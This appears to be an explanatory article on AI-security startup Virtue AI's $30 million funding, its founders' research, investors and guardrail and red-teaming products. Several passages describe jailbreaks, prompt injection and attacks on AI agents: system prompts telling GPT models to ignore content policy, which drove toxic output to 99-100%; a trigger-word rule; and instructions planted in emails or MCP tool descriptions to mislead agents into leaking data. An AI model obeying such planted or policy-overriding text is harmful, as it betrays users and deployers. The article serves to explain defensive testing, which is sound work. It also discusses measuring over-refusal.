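# Virtue AI's $30 million seed and Series A funding of April 2025

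## The founders and the research behind the company, to early 2025

Virtue AI is a San Francisco company that sells software for testing AI systems and protecting them while they run. On 15 April 2025 it announced that investors had put $30 million into the company across its seed and Series A stages. Two venture capital firms, Walden Catalyst Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the investment. Seed and Series A are usually the first two stages of venture capital, in which investors buy shares in a young company.

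Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the faults. A guardrail is a separate model or rule set that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs and blocks those that break a policy. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model then follows. Prompt injection is most worrying for AI agents, which produce text but also use tools to take actions such as reading files or running code. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

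### Four academics

Bo Li, the chief executive, has held posts at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Chicago. She studies why machine-learning systems break, leak private data or fail under attack. Before starting the company, she received a Sloan Research Fellowship, a place on MIT Technology Review's list of innovators under 35 and the IJCAI Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers, according to Leiphone's *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese-language article about the company from July 2026.

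Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a MacArthur Fellow, sits on the board. She came to AI from computer security, where her 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis is a classic, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese-language profile by 机器之心. Taint analysis marks data from an untrusted source and tracks it through a running program to see whether it reaches a place where it could do damage. Prompt injection is a related problem, because a language model also has to process untrusted text without following instructions in it.

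Sanmi Koyejo, of Stanford, is the chief responsible AI officer. Much of his best-known work is about measurement. In a paper with Rylan Schaeffer and Brando Miranda, he argued that the "emergent abilities" of large language models, skills that seem to appear suddenly once a model is big enough, often come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right a little more often as it grows. A score that counts only wholly correct answers will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the model improved gradually. The paper was one of two outstanding main-track papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023).

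The fourth founder is Carlos Guestrin, also of Stanford. Lightspeed's *Virtue AI*, a page on the investor's website, lists him as chief scientist. Machine-learning practitioners know him for XGBoost, a widely used prediction method, and LIME, a technique for explaining individual predictions of opaque models. Later accounts tend to omit him. Meta hired the other three founders in June 2026, as Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported, and 机器之心 called Li and Koyejo Song's "other two" co-founders.

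### DecodingTrust

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in June 2023, did more than any other research for the founders' standing as a group. It tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for many kinds of faults. Its 19 authors include Li, Song and Koyejo, but not Guestrin.

Most earlier work had looked at one kind of fault at a time. Wang and colleagues covered eight, and compared the models' performance under ordinary conditions with their performance when part of the prompt was meant to mislead them. The misleading text could be in the system prompt, where an application's developer sets the model's role and tone, or in the user prompt, which contains the request. It could also be in the worked examples that users often add, since an attacker can tamper with those. Because OpenAI kept updating its models, the researchers tested two fixed versions, GPT-3.5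 as of 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 as of 14 March. They summarized the results for each aspect as a score out of 100, where higher is better.

| Aspect of trustworthiness | What the tests looked at | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Abusive language in the worst of several continuations | 47.00 | 41.00 |
| Stereotype bias | Agreement with stereotyped statements about groups | 87.00 | 77.00 |
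| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on text with small changes designed to fool a model | 56.69 | 64.04 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Handling of unusual styles and of events after training | 73.58 | 87.55 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Accuracy when the worked examples mislead | 81.28 | 77.94 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from training or from the conversation | 70.13 | 66.11 |
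| Machine ethics | Telling wrong acts from acceptable ones | 86.38 | 76.60 |
| Fairness | Even-handed predictions across demographic groups | 77.57 | 63.67 |

GPT-4, the newer and more capable model, scored lower on six of the eight totals. (Wang and colleagues also credit GPT-4 in their text with the best result on adversarial demonstrations, but GPT-3.5 scored higher there in their own results.) Several of the totals combine results from ordinary and hostile conditions, and the mix can determine which model ranks higher. On stereotypes, both models scored 99 under an ordinary system prompt. When the system prompt pushed for bias against a named group, GPT-3.5 fell to 64 and GPT-4 to 40.

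In similar tests for toxicity, the researchers gave each model the openings of sentences, collected 25 continuations of each, and counted how often an automated scorer rated at least one as toxic. With harmless openings and an ordinary system prompt, that happened for 1.2% of prompts with GPT-3.5 and 0.3% with GPT-4, against 31% for the largest version of the older GPT-3. So OpenAI's safety training had worked well. But when the researchers added instructions to ignore the content policy, the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rose to 99% and 100%. Of 33 system prompts they wrote to provoke toxic text, those that asked for it directly worked better on average than elaborate role-play.

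For machine ethics, they asked the models to judge 200 descriptions of immoral acts and counted how many each model called acceptable. GPT-3.5 accepted 6% and GPT-4 accepted 4%. Adding one line that loosened the standard of wrongdoing raised those rates to 20% and 100%. With a different line, the rates were 33% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4. The newer model was easier to mislead with most of the attacks, but not all.

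The privacy tests used the Enron emails, a large archive of a failed company's correspondence that the researchers suspected was in the training data. They gave GPT-4 five examples of other people's names and email addresses, then asked for a target's address. GPT-4 got up to 48% of the addresses exactly right when the examples shared the target's email domain, but fewer than 1% when they did not. The model had evidently memorized some of the data, but an attacker needed prior knowledge, such as the target's email domain, to extract much of it.

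Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, though the better model, is easier to mislead than GPT-3.5 because it follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. Some of their other results fit this explanation. When a system prompt told the models to protect personal details mentioned earlier in a conversation, GPT-4 protected every type tested, while GPT-3.5 leaked several. In another experiment, they added a rule to the task description that a meaningless trigger word should produce a fixed answer. GPT-4 followed the rule 100% of the time and still classified clean text with 95% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 followed it about 35% of the time.

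The explanation is a good one, though the researchers qualify it with "potentially." They could reach the models only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not vary instruction-following while holding the rest of the training fixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in size, data and safety training, any of which might have contributed.

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language technology, calls *DecodingTrust* "one of the first holistic evaluation protocols for proprietary models" and classes such benchmarks as snapshots of a single moment. The scores describe two models from March 2023 and should not guide anyone's choice of model today. None of the eight aspects covers an agent that acts through tools, whereas by June 2026 Song's Berkeley group was testing systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on whole pieces of economically valuable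 work, as 机器之心 reported. The method of comparing ordinary and hostile conditions has aged better. In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), Li was already describing the project as an evaluation platform, which could easily be developed into a product.

In its 2025 press release, Virtue AI said its technology built on research that the National Security Agency (NSA) had recognized, including a "seminal, award-winning paper by co-founders". The release did not name the paper, but it is almost certainly *DecodingTrust*, which won the outstanding paper award in the benchmark category at NeurIPS 2023, according to Globerson and colleagues. Koyejo's paper on emergent abilities also won a prize at that conference, but only one of the founders co-wrote it and it is not about vulnerabilities. On 10 December 2024, the NSA (2024) announced that *DecodingTrust* had won its 12th annual Best Scientific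 Cybersecurity Paper Competition, from a field of 42 papers nominated by the public. Adam Tagert, who directs the agency's Science of Security program, praised the evaluation framework as something other people could use on future models. The award recognized the research, and the agency's judges did not assess the company's products.

### From laws to test prompts

A second piece of the founders' research is closer to what a corporate compliance department wants. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) drew its list of harms from legal and company documents, whereas benchmark designers had usually relied on earlier papers or common sense. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned that list into a test in *AIR-Bench 2024*. The benchmark paper dates from July 2024, nine months before the funding announcement, and five of its twelve authors, including Li and Song, give Virtue AI as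 an affiliation.

The researchers collected every risk mentioned in eight sets of government rules, from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. They sorted the risks into a tree with four broad headings at the top, 45 categories at the third level and 314 specific risks at the bottom. The most comprehensive of three existing benchmarks covered 32 of the 45 categories. None of the three tested for automated decision-making, such as whether a model will rule on someone's loan application without adding a caution, although regulators in all three jurisdictions had written about it.

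Zeng and colleagues then used language models to draft 5,694 risky requests matching the 314 risks, and people edited them. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for anything ambiguous and 0 for real help with the request. Its scores agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Refusal rates across 22 models ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for the best of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. The models were generally good at refusing hate speech but poor at refusing to give advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law.

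A refusal rate is a crude measure of safety, since a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the researchers concede that full refusal may not be desirable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the benchmark tests models alone, with single requests, and does not explain how a score translates into risk once a model is in use. The paper also credits the benchmark with being open about whose definition of harm it adopts. That was the useful part for a company about to sell testing by risk category, because a bank can show its regulator a result filed under the regulator's own headings. VirtueRed, the company's red-teaming product, went on sale with a similar list of more than 320 categories.

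### Why start a company

Lightspeed says the company was founded in 2024. In the press release, the founders said they started it because businesses had to choose between deploying AI quickly at greater risk and adding safety measures that slowed everything down. Li referred in the same release to "subpar evaluation methods, inefficient guardrails, and manual processes". According to Leiphone, she found that corporate customers cared little about benchmark scores and mostly wanted to know whether they could safely put a system into production.

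Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* traces the founders' motive to "preventable security breaches" they had seen in AI systems already in use. As an example, it reports that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a bereavement discount that did not exist, which legally obliged the airline to offer it.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the discount did exist. Air Canada sold reduced fares to people travelling after a death in the immediate family, but it did not let them claim the reduction after they had travelled. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted the chatbot on the airline's website. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36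 and applied in time, but got no refund. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. It did not order Air Canada to offer the discount to anyone else.

Air Canada's website contradicted itself and a customer lost money. It is hard to see a security breach in this, since nobody attacked the chatbot, no data leaked and no one got access to anything. The chatbot may not have been AI in the relevant sense. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves the point unclear. If someone at the airline had typed the wrong rule into a script, a jailbreak test would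 not have found the mistake.

The example fits better under a broader meaning of AI security. Virtue AI lists hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, alongside prompt injection and data poisoning as risks of deployment, and Li's definition of AI security, as Leiphone reports it, includes abnormal behavior as well as attacks and misuse. A buyer may not care much about the distinction between mistakes and attacks, because a guardrail that compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's published policy could have caught this error too. "Preventable" therefore seems fair. But protection against mistakes is different from protection against attackers, since a filter can be excellent at spotting a wrong refund rule and still fail against a person trying to get past it.

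The Air Canada case is stronger evidence that the company has a market than that its view of security is right. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal held that a business is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

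## The April 2025 round and its investors

Virtue AI had about 20 employees when it announced the $30 million in funding. Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst were the lead investors. The company also named Prosperity7, Factory, Osage University Partners, Lip-Bu Tan, Amarjit Gill and Chris Ré, all of whom it called "existing investors". SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI raises $30M in funding for its AI safety tools* (2025) reports that the money came in two rounds.

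Virtue AI did not say how much it raised at each stage, when either stage closed, at what valuation, or what share of the company the investors received. Neither lead investor's account of the deal gives these details. If the company filed a Form D, the notice that US startups usually send to the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares, it would show dates and amounts but not the valuation, so the investors' share could not be calculated from it.

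If the smaller backers were already investors, the company probably received some of the money before April and may have spent part of it by then. Lightspeed lists its investment as a seed investment made in 2025. If that is right, the seed and Series A were at most a few months apart.

At least one database, StartupIntros (2025), gives the total as $60 million. It lists a $30 million Series A on 1 April 2025 and a $30 million seed round on 15 April, and adds the two together. Both entries name Walden Catalyst and either Lightspeed or its partner James Alcorn as leads, and the seed round is dated two weeks after the Series A, although seed rounds normally come first. A person or a program probably read "$30 million in seed and Series A funding" as $30 million for each. Preqin's *Virtue AI Inc* correctly gives $30 million for both stages combined. Two other databases also count the money once,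 although Fundable files it under seed and VCBacked under Series A.

### Who the investors are

Lightspeed managed about $30 billion at the time and invests in companies of all sizes. Its partners on the deal were Alcorn and Guru Chahal. Chahal specializes in young companies that sell cloud, security and other software to businesses. According to Purdue University's *Guru Chahal*, he joined Lightspeed in 2012, left to help build Avi Networks, one of his own investments, and returned after VMware bought it in 2019.

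Walden Catalyst backs early-stage companies in the United States, Europe and Israel whose products depend on difficult science or engineering. Young Sohn and Lip-Bu Tan lead the firm. Tan also invested in Virtue AI personally.

Prosperity7 belongs to Aramco Ventures, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company. Most of Aramco Ventures' programs look for technology that the oil company can use, such as ways to cut emissions, but Prosperity7 invests in "disruptive technologies" more broadly, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aramco Ventures*. Gad (2026) puts the fund at $3 billion. Virtue AI's announcement describes no role for Prosperity7 beyond investing.

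Osage University Partners is a more obvious match for a company founded by four professors. It invests only in startups that commercialize university research and shares its profits with the more than 100 institutions it works with, according to MIT's *Osage University Partners*.

Amarjit Gill comes from the chip industry. He co-founded SiByte (bought by Broadcom), PA Semi (bought by Apple) and Agnilux (bought by Google), according to VCDir's *Amarjit Gill*.

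Chris Ré, a Stanford computer scientist like Koyejo and Guestrin, has founded many companies. On his Stanford page, where he lists his business interests to disclose his conflicts, he writes that he built and owns Factory "with friends and family". This is almost certainly the Factory in Virtue AI's announcement. Fundable's *Factory* describes a venture firm in Menlo Park, founded in 2021, that backs young AI companies, several of which Ré co-founded.

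StartupIntros also names Walden International, Thomas Tull and Varsha Rao as investors. Given its mistake over the total, those names need a better source.

### How the investors overlap

Four of the eight backers were Tan, Ré and two venture firms connected to them. Tan invested personally and through Walden Catalyst, and Ré invested personally and through Factory. Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) also describes Factory HQ Fund as a venture fund affiliated with Tan. The two men had worked on the same companies before. Ré co-founded the AI chip company SambaNova, where Tan became executive chairman, and Factory incubated Rivos, another chip company, which Tan chaired.

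Tan had also become chief executive of Intel on 18 March, four weeks before Virtue AI's announcement. Intel (2025) had announced the appointment on 12 March. He kept his position at Walden Catalyst, and Fortune (2025) still called him its founding managing partner that August. Virtue AI quoted him under his Walden Catalyst title and did not mention Intel, but press reports did, including those from SiliconANGLE and SecurityWeek (*Virtue AI Attracts $30M Investment to Address Critical AI Deployment Risks*). Intel was not among the named investors, though a reader could easily have thought it had endorsed the company.

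Tan's two roles have caused trouble elsewhere. According to *Intel said to have pursued deals that boosted CEO's fortune* (2025), a Reuters report in The Irish Times, he proposed in summer 2025, while still chairman of Rivos, that Intel buy the company. Intel's board told him he had a conflict of interest. Intel still made an offer later, after Meta had made one, but Meta raised its bid and won. Some of Reuters' sources valued the final package at around $4 billion, about twice the valuation Rivos had been seeking from investors.

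Intel bars Tan from attending or voting in decision meetings where he has a conflict. For investments by Intel Capital, the company's venture arm, the decision then passes to the chief financial officer, who reports to Tan. Two corporate governance experts told Reuters that he should have gone further, for example by selling his holdings or putting them in a blind trust. Intel disputed that his deals posed any problem.

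None of these reports involves Virtue AI. A conflict would arise if Intel invested in the company, bought its products or tried to acquire it. Intel's proxy statement lists four unnamed companies in which both Intel Capital and Tan's funds hold shares. One of them, an "AI technology company" that Factory had also backed, is probably not Virtue AI, because Intel Capital already owned 14.9% of it before a funding round in January 2026, and Virtue AI did not name Intel Capital among its investors.

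Lightspeed had a more immediate conflict. On 27 March 2025, 19 days before Virtue AI's announcement, the startup Straiker announced $21 million from Lightspeed and Bain Capital Ventures. *Straiker Launches with $21 Million to Safeguard AI* (Shah and Kurupati, 2025) describes one product that attacked a customer's AI applications to find weaknesses and another that blocked threats while the applications ran. Virtue AI was selling much the same combination. Venture firms often avoid backing direct rivals because founders share confidential plans with their investors. Different partners spoke for Lightspeed in the two announcements, and the firm may have expected the companies' businesses to diverge. Ré's page also lists Straiker and Guardrails, another company in the field, among those he advises or invests in.

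### What the customer endorsements are worth

Virtue AI's announcement quoted two customers, Uber and Glean, which makes AI software for searching and using a company's internal information. Lightspeed is also an investor in Glean, as Axios pointed out. The press release lists Glean among Lightspeed's investments near the end but does not mention the connection beside the quotation.

Glean and Virtue AI share an investor, Lightspeed, so Glean's endorsement is weaker evidence that Virtue AI could win customers on the open market. Venture capitalists routinely introduce their portfolio companies to one another, and Purdue University's profile of Chahal mentions the "extensive customer network" he uses to help founders. Lightspeed also stood to gain if Virtue AI looked successful. But the endorsement may well be sincere, because Glean sells to businesses that care about data security and would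 take a real risk by using a poor guardrail to please an investor.

Uber is the better reference because the release does not list it among Lightspeed's companies. Its product manager, Kai Wang, said Uber had been "collaborating closely" with Virtue AI to set up content safety guardrails. Neither customer said how much it paid, how widely it used the products or how well they performed against an alternative.

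The same issue arises with Anthropic, another Lightspeed investment. Virtue AI did not name Anthropic as a customer in April 2025, although Axios reported that Virtue AI had several frontier labs as customers. In July, Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025) named Anthropic, NVIDIA, Uber and Glean as organizations that used Virtue AI to secure AI systems in production. This is useful evidence that Anthropic was a customer, but Together AI was announcing that it would offer Virtue AI's guardrail to its own customers, and one of its co-founders, Ré, was an investor in Virtue AI.

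### The investors' case

The investors had just bought shares in Virtue AI, so their praise for it is best read as sales material. Chahal and Alcorn said the company had reached "a leadership position atop the fast-growing AI red-teaming and guardrails category", and they expected demand to rise as businesses put language models into everyday use. When Straiker announced its funding, another Lightspeed partner said Lightspeed had been "waiting for the right team and technology, until we came across Straiker". Lightspeed had invested in both companies, though at most one of them could have been the clear leader.

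In *Why We Invested in Virtue AI*, Walden Catalyst argued that businesses were adopting AI faster than they could secure it, and that older security products were not built for problems such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. The firm admired the founders' research and liked that the platform combined testing, guardrails and policy tools. It also said that early customers such as Uber and Glean validated "both the need and the quality" of the products.

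The argument that companies need the product is fairly strong. The Air Canada case had already shown that a chatbot's mistake could cost its owner money, and companies were beginning to give AI agents access to their systems. The argument that the product works well is much weaker, because a customer can sign up early for a product that later disappoints. The founders' research was the only part of the case that outsiders could check. Walden Catalyst gave no revenue, customer numbers or test results, and Tan cited "impressive market traction" in the press release without giving figures.

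### How the sum compares

| Announced | Company | Amount | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Straiker | $21 million, first funding | Testing and guarding AI applications and agents |
| April 2025 | Virtue AI | $30 million, seed and Series A combined | Testing and guarding AI models, applications and agents |
| June 2026 | A | $37 million | Using AI to attack a customer's systems and help fix the weaknesses |
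| June 2026 | Straiker | $64 million, Series A | As above, plus finding the agents a company already runs |

Straiker is the closest comparison. Virtue AI's $30 million was larger than Straiker's first funding, but it covered two stages, an average of $15 million each. According to SecurityWeek's *Straiker Raises $64 Million for AI Security Platform*, Straiker's Series A took its total to $85 million, nearly three times what Virtue AI raised over the same two stages. Lightspeed invested again in Straiker's Series A, which four other firms led.

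This does not mean investors in April 2025 thought less of Virtue AI. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advised Straiker, dates Straiker's Series A announcement to 29 June 2026, 15 months after the first funding. By then Straiker had more of a record, and AI agents had become a bigger concern for businesses.

The startup A is a looser match, because it uses AI to look for security holes in a company's ordinary systems as well as newer ones. Fortune (2026) reports that an early trial found 1.2 million sensitive customer records that had been exposed for seven years. Chahal backed A too. By mid-2026, Lightspeed had therefore invested in at least three startups, including Virtue AI, that used automated attacks to find security flaws.

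### What the company planned to do with the money

Virtue AI and Bo Li made several statements in April 2025 that can be compared with later events:

- **Staff.** Li told Axios that she planned to go from 20 people to around 50 during 2025, hiring for business development and machine learning.
- **Products and sales.** The company said it would expand its platform and strengthen its presence in the market. It set no targets for either.
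- **Coverage.** Li hoped that within a year, so by about April 2026, Virtue AI would help protect "most AI product layers", including chatbots, codebases, agents and models.
- **New regions.** Preqin reports a plan to expand into Asia and South America by the end of 2025. Neither the company's announcement nor Axios mentions it, so it is less certain than the others.

SiliconANGLE, which drew on the Axios report, gives the period for the third goal as 12 years. This is a misprint, probably for 12 months.

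Only the staffing plan includes a number. The coverage goal could mean that Virtue AI would have a product for each of the four layers Li named, which a company of 50 people might manage in a year. It could also mean that Virtue AI would protect most of the AI products businesses use, which would have been extraordinary for a startup of any size.

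## The products and the business, April 2025 to June 2026

Virtue AI presented three products when it announced its funding. VirtueRed tests an AI system before release, VirtueGuard screens the system's inputs and outputs once it is in use, and VirtueAgent interprets written policies so that staff do not have to turn them into rules by hand. By early 2026, the company's main launches were for AI agents.

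### How VirtueRed tests a model

A customer first gives VirtueRed access to the model. If a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts it, the customer enters the model's name and an access key, according to Virtue AI's *VirtueRed Usage Guide*. A customer that hosts the model itself installs a small Python program that receives VirtueRed's prompts over the internet, passes them to the model and sends back the answers. The customer then chooses which tests to run and starts the scan. Afterwards, the customer can download a summary report, a file of every failure and the full record of the scan. SiliconANGLE noted at launch that the report also recommends fixes.

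The test menu has 83 entries for the EU's AI Act, 72 for the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), 64 for AI companies' own policies, 78 for healthcare and finance, and 98 for more general problems such as bias, hallucination and brand damage. Including the tests for images and video, the total from the guide's headings is 563. Virtue AI advertised more than 320 categories at launch and more than 1,000 by early 2026, according to Techzine's *Virtue AI builds red team dream team for agentic AI lifecyle*.

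These totals overstate the variety. The same 12 kinds of cyberattack appear under both the AI Act and the company policies. The GDPR list pairs each of eight kinds of misuse with each of eight kinds of personal data, which makes 64 entries, although its heading gives the number as 72.

The legal labels also need care. The guide lists gambling, payday lending and pyramid schemes under Article 7 of the AI Act, which covers how the EU can change its list of high-risk uses. A good result in that category means the model handled the prompts Virtue AI associates with Article 7. It can't show that the customer complies with the Act, which also requires things that prompts can't test, such as record-keeping and human oversight.

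One useful group of tests looks for "over-cautiousness", meaning refusals of harmless requests. *AIR-Bench 2024*, the founders' earlier benchmark, had no such check.

The guide does not explain how VirtueRed decides that an answer is a failure. VirtueRed probably uses a language model as its judge, as *AIR-Bench 2024* did. A customer can check the reported failures by hand, but would have to go through the full record to find any that the judge missed.

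### How VirtueGuard screens messages

VirtueGuard is the company's guardrail. In July 2025 the cloud company Together AI began offering it to developers, who could turn it on by adding one setting to their requests. VirtueGuard returned a verdict, the categories of harm involved, a confidence score and a short explanation. In Together AI's example, it flagged a request for a phishing email under non-violent crime and privacy, with a confidence of 0.94. (The announcement promises 12 risk categories but lists 11.)

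ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* gives some technical detail about the text version, VirtueGuard-Text-Lite. It is a transformer, the same broad type of model as a chatbot, and works out the meaning of each word by comparing it with other words, a process called attention. Comparing every word with every other is slow in long texts, so VirtueGuard combines this "global" attention with a faster "local" kind that compares only nearby words. The global comparisons help the model detect when a harmless-looking sentence means something else in context.

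ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other office work, uses VirtueGuard alongside gpt-oss-120b, a much more general model from OpenAI, to look for offensive text and prompt injection. The card does not describe how the two models work together. VirtueGuard may check every message and pass doubtful cases to the slower OpenAI model, or ServiceNow may run both on every message.

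### What became of VirtueAgent

Virtue AI called VirtueAgent a security agent that "automatically interprets" a company's own policies and the regulations it has to follow. In practice, it would take a written rule, such as a bank's ban on personal investment advice from its chatbot, and work out which answers would break it. VirtueRed could then test for those answers and VirtueGuard could block them. SiliconANGLE gave a different example, in which VirtueAgent identified the databases an employee's account could access.

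Virtue AI did not keep the name VirtueAgent. A later listing in CybersecTools, a directory of security products, gives the core products as VirtueRed, VirtueGuard and VirtueGov, the last for "unified governance". In 2026 the company also launched PolicyGuard, for writing and enforcing AI policies, according to its press release *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*. VirtueGov and PolicyGuard probably took over VirtueAgent's functions.

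### The performance claims

Virtue AI and Together AI made several claims about VirtueGuard that sound precise:

| Claim | Announced | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 times faster | April 2025 | Llama Guard 3, for text | Virtue AI |
| 40-50% better performance | April 2025 | Unnamed "alternatives" | Virtue AI |
| 8-millisecond response | July 2025 | Unnamed cloud providers, over 400 milliseconds | Not stated |
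| F1 score of 89% | July 2025 | AWS Bedrock 76%, Azure 81% | Not stated |
| False positive rate of 5.8% | July 2025 | AWS 23.5% | Not stated |

Llama Guard 3 is Meta's free guardrail model. The launch release did not name it, but SiliconANGLE did. The July figures come from Together AI's announcement, which does not name the test set either. Virtue AI most likely supplied the figures, and Together AI was selling the product in any case.

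The claim of "40-50% better performance" is the weakest, because it has neither a baseline nor a unit. The July scores don't support it for the two competitors they cover. Virtue AI's F1 of 89% is about 17% higher than Amazon's 76% and 10% higher than Microsoft's 81%. The launch claim may refer to other rivals, or to images and audio, where competition was perhaps weaker.

The speed claim is easier to believe, since a small model on a good chip can process a short message in a few milliseconds. But a request to a cloud provider also has to travel over the internet, which can take more than 8 milliseconds by itself. The comparison may therefore include network delay for VirtueGuard's rivals but not for VirtueGuard.

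No outside tester seems to have published scores for VirtueGuard. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, itself a maker of guardrail models, covered Llama Guard 3 and many others but not VirtueGuard. Artificial Analysis ran the models on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets and published the instructions it gave each one. It also noted that there is no common standard for testing guardrails, so a buyer can't assume that one company's 89% means the same as another's.

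### Why false alarms matter more than F1

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. This makes it a reasonable summary of the two, but precision depends on how common harmful messages are.

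A hypothetical filter catches 89% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. (These figures are illustrative, not measurements of VirtueGuard.) On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, its precision, recall and F1 are all 89%. If the same filter screened a million messages from real users, 1% of them harmful, it would correctly flag 8,900 of the 10,000 harmful messages and wrongly flag 108,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 13 would be right, and F1 would fall to 14%.

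Real traffic is much more like the second case. In ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot, only about 7% are toxic. Even at that rate, if the filter in the illustration blocked every prompt it flagged, more than six in ten of the blocked prompts would not be toxic.

The most interesting figure in Together AI's announcement is therefore the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that a filter wrongly flags. At 5.8%, VirtueGuard would raise about 57,000 false alarms in the same million messages, compared with about 233,000 at the rate given for AWS. If those rates held on a customer's own traffic, the difference in false alarms would matter far more to them than the gap in F1.

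That assumption is doubtful, because the rate depends on which harmless messages the testers choose. Ordinary office questions will set off few false alarms. But XSTest, one of the sets Artificial Analysis used, includes 250 safe prompts full of words that often appear in dangerous requests, and a filter that relies on suspicious words will wrongly flag many of them.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on the product. Many false alarms may be acceptable in a clinical tool to avoid a single miss, as Artificial Analysis points out, but a chat app with that many would lose users. A false alarm does less harm if it sends the message to a second model for review instead of blocking it.

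### From messages to agents

On 29 January 2026 Virtue AI announced AgentSuite, a set of tools for testing and controlling AI agents. An agent can do harm without writing anything a content filter would flag. For example, it might open a file of customer records, summarize it, and email the summary to an address outside the company. Each step can be a normal part of an agent's work, but together they may amount to a data leak. Leiphone makes the same point about an agent that reads a file, calls a tool, writes code and changes a setting. Checking each message separately misses the problem because the harm depends on where the data came from and where it went.

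This is close to the idea behind Dawn Song's work on taint analysis. But data is harder to follow through a language model than through an ordinary program, because the model can reword it or mix it with other material, leaving no exact copy to trace.

AgentSuite tries to deal with the problem at several points. The main parts, as described in Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents*, are:

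- **MCPGuard** examines MCP servers. It scans their code for known types of weakness and their tool descriptions for prompt injections. The descriptions matter because an agent reads them to learn what a tool does, so a malicious one can give it orders.
- **ActionGuard** watches the agent's sequence of actions and alerts the customer when they look unsafe or break its policies.
- **The Unified Agent Gateway** sits between agents and all their tools. It blocks requests that break the customer's security policies, and Virtue AI said it adds less than 10 milliseconds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI debuts AgentSuite platform to help enterprises secure AI agents* (2026).
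- **Access controls and logs** limit which tools and data each agent can use, and keep a record for later investigation.

AgentSuite also includes a version of VirtueRed that attacks agents in simulated settings. It can run whenever developers update an agent, so they can find new weaknesses before release.

An alert sent after an agent has made a payment helps with the investigation but does not bring the money back. The gateway can block a request before it reaches a tool, but only if the customer's policy covers it. A policy that considers one request at a time, like a message filter, can miss harm that is only visible across several requests. The product's value therefore depends on how well ActionGuard judges whole sequences, and Virtue AI published no detection rates for it.

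False alarms are also a bigger problem for agents, and a guardrail that works well enough for a chatbot could make an agent almost useless. Together AI gave a false-alarm rate of 5.8% for VirtueGuard on messages. If a guardrail wrongly stopped the same share of an agent's harmless steps, and its mistakes were independent, an agent that needed 20 steps to finish a harmless job would get through without interruption only about 30% of the time.

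### Agent ForgingGround

Virtue AI (2026) announced Agent ForgingGround, an addition to AgentSuite, on 17 March. It is a test environment with more than 50 imitation business systems, including versions of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. The customer's agent does its normal work there while an attacking agent tries to mislead it, for example by planting instructions in emails, documents or tool descriptions. An attack can begin in one system and cause damage in another. Help Net Security's *Virtue AI brings continuous stress testing to enterprise AI agents* (2026) also describes tests of several agents working together.

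Virtue AI built the imitation systems from scratch instead of connecting the agent to real accounts. This allows aggressive attacks without the risk of leaking real data or spending real money. It also makes results easier to judge, because the software can check the state of the imitation system after an attack, for example whether a payment went through. This is more reliable than asking a language model to decide whether a transcript looks bad. Developers can also reset the system and rerun the test after a fix, although one pass does not prove much because an agent may behave differently on each run.

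The approach depends on how closely the imitations match the real products. Virtue AI called its results "transferable" but did not publish a comparison between attacks in Agent ForgingGround and attacks on live systems.

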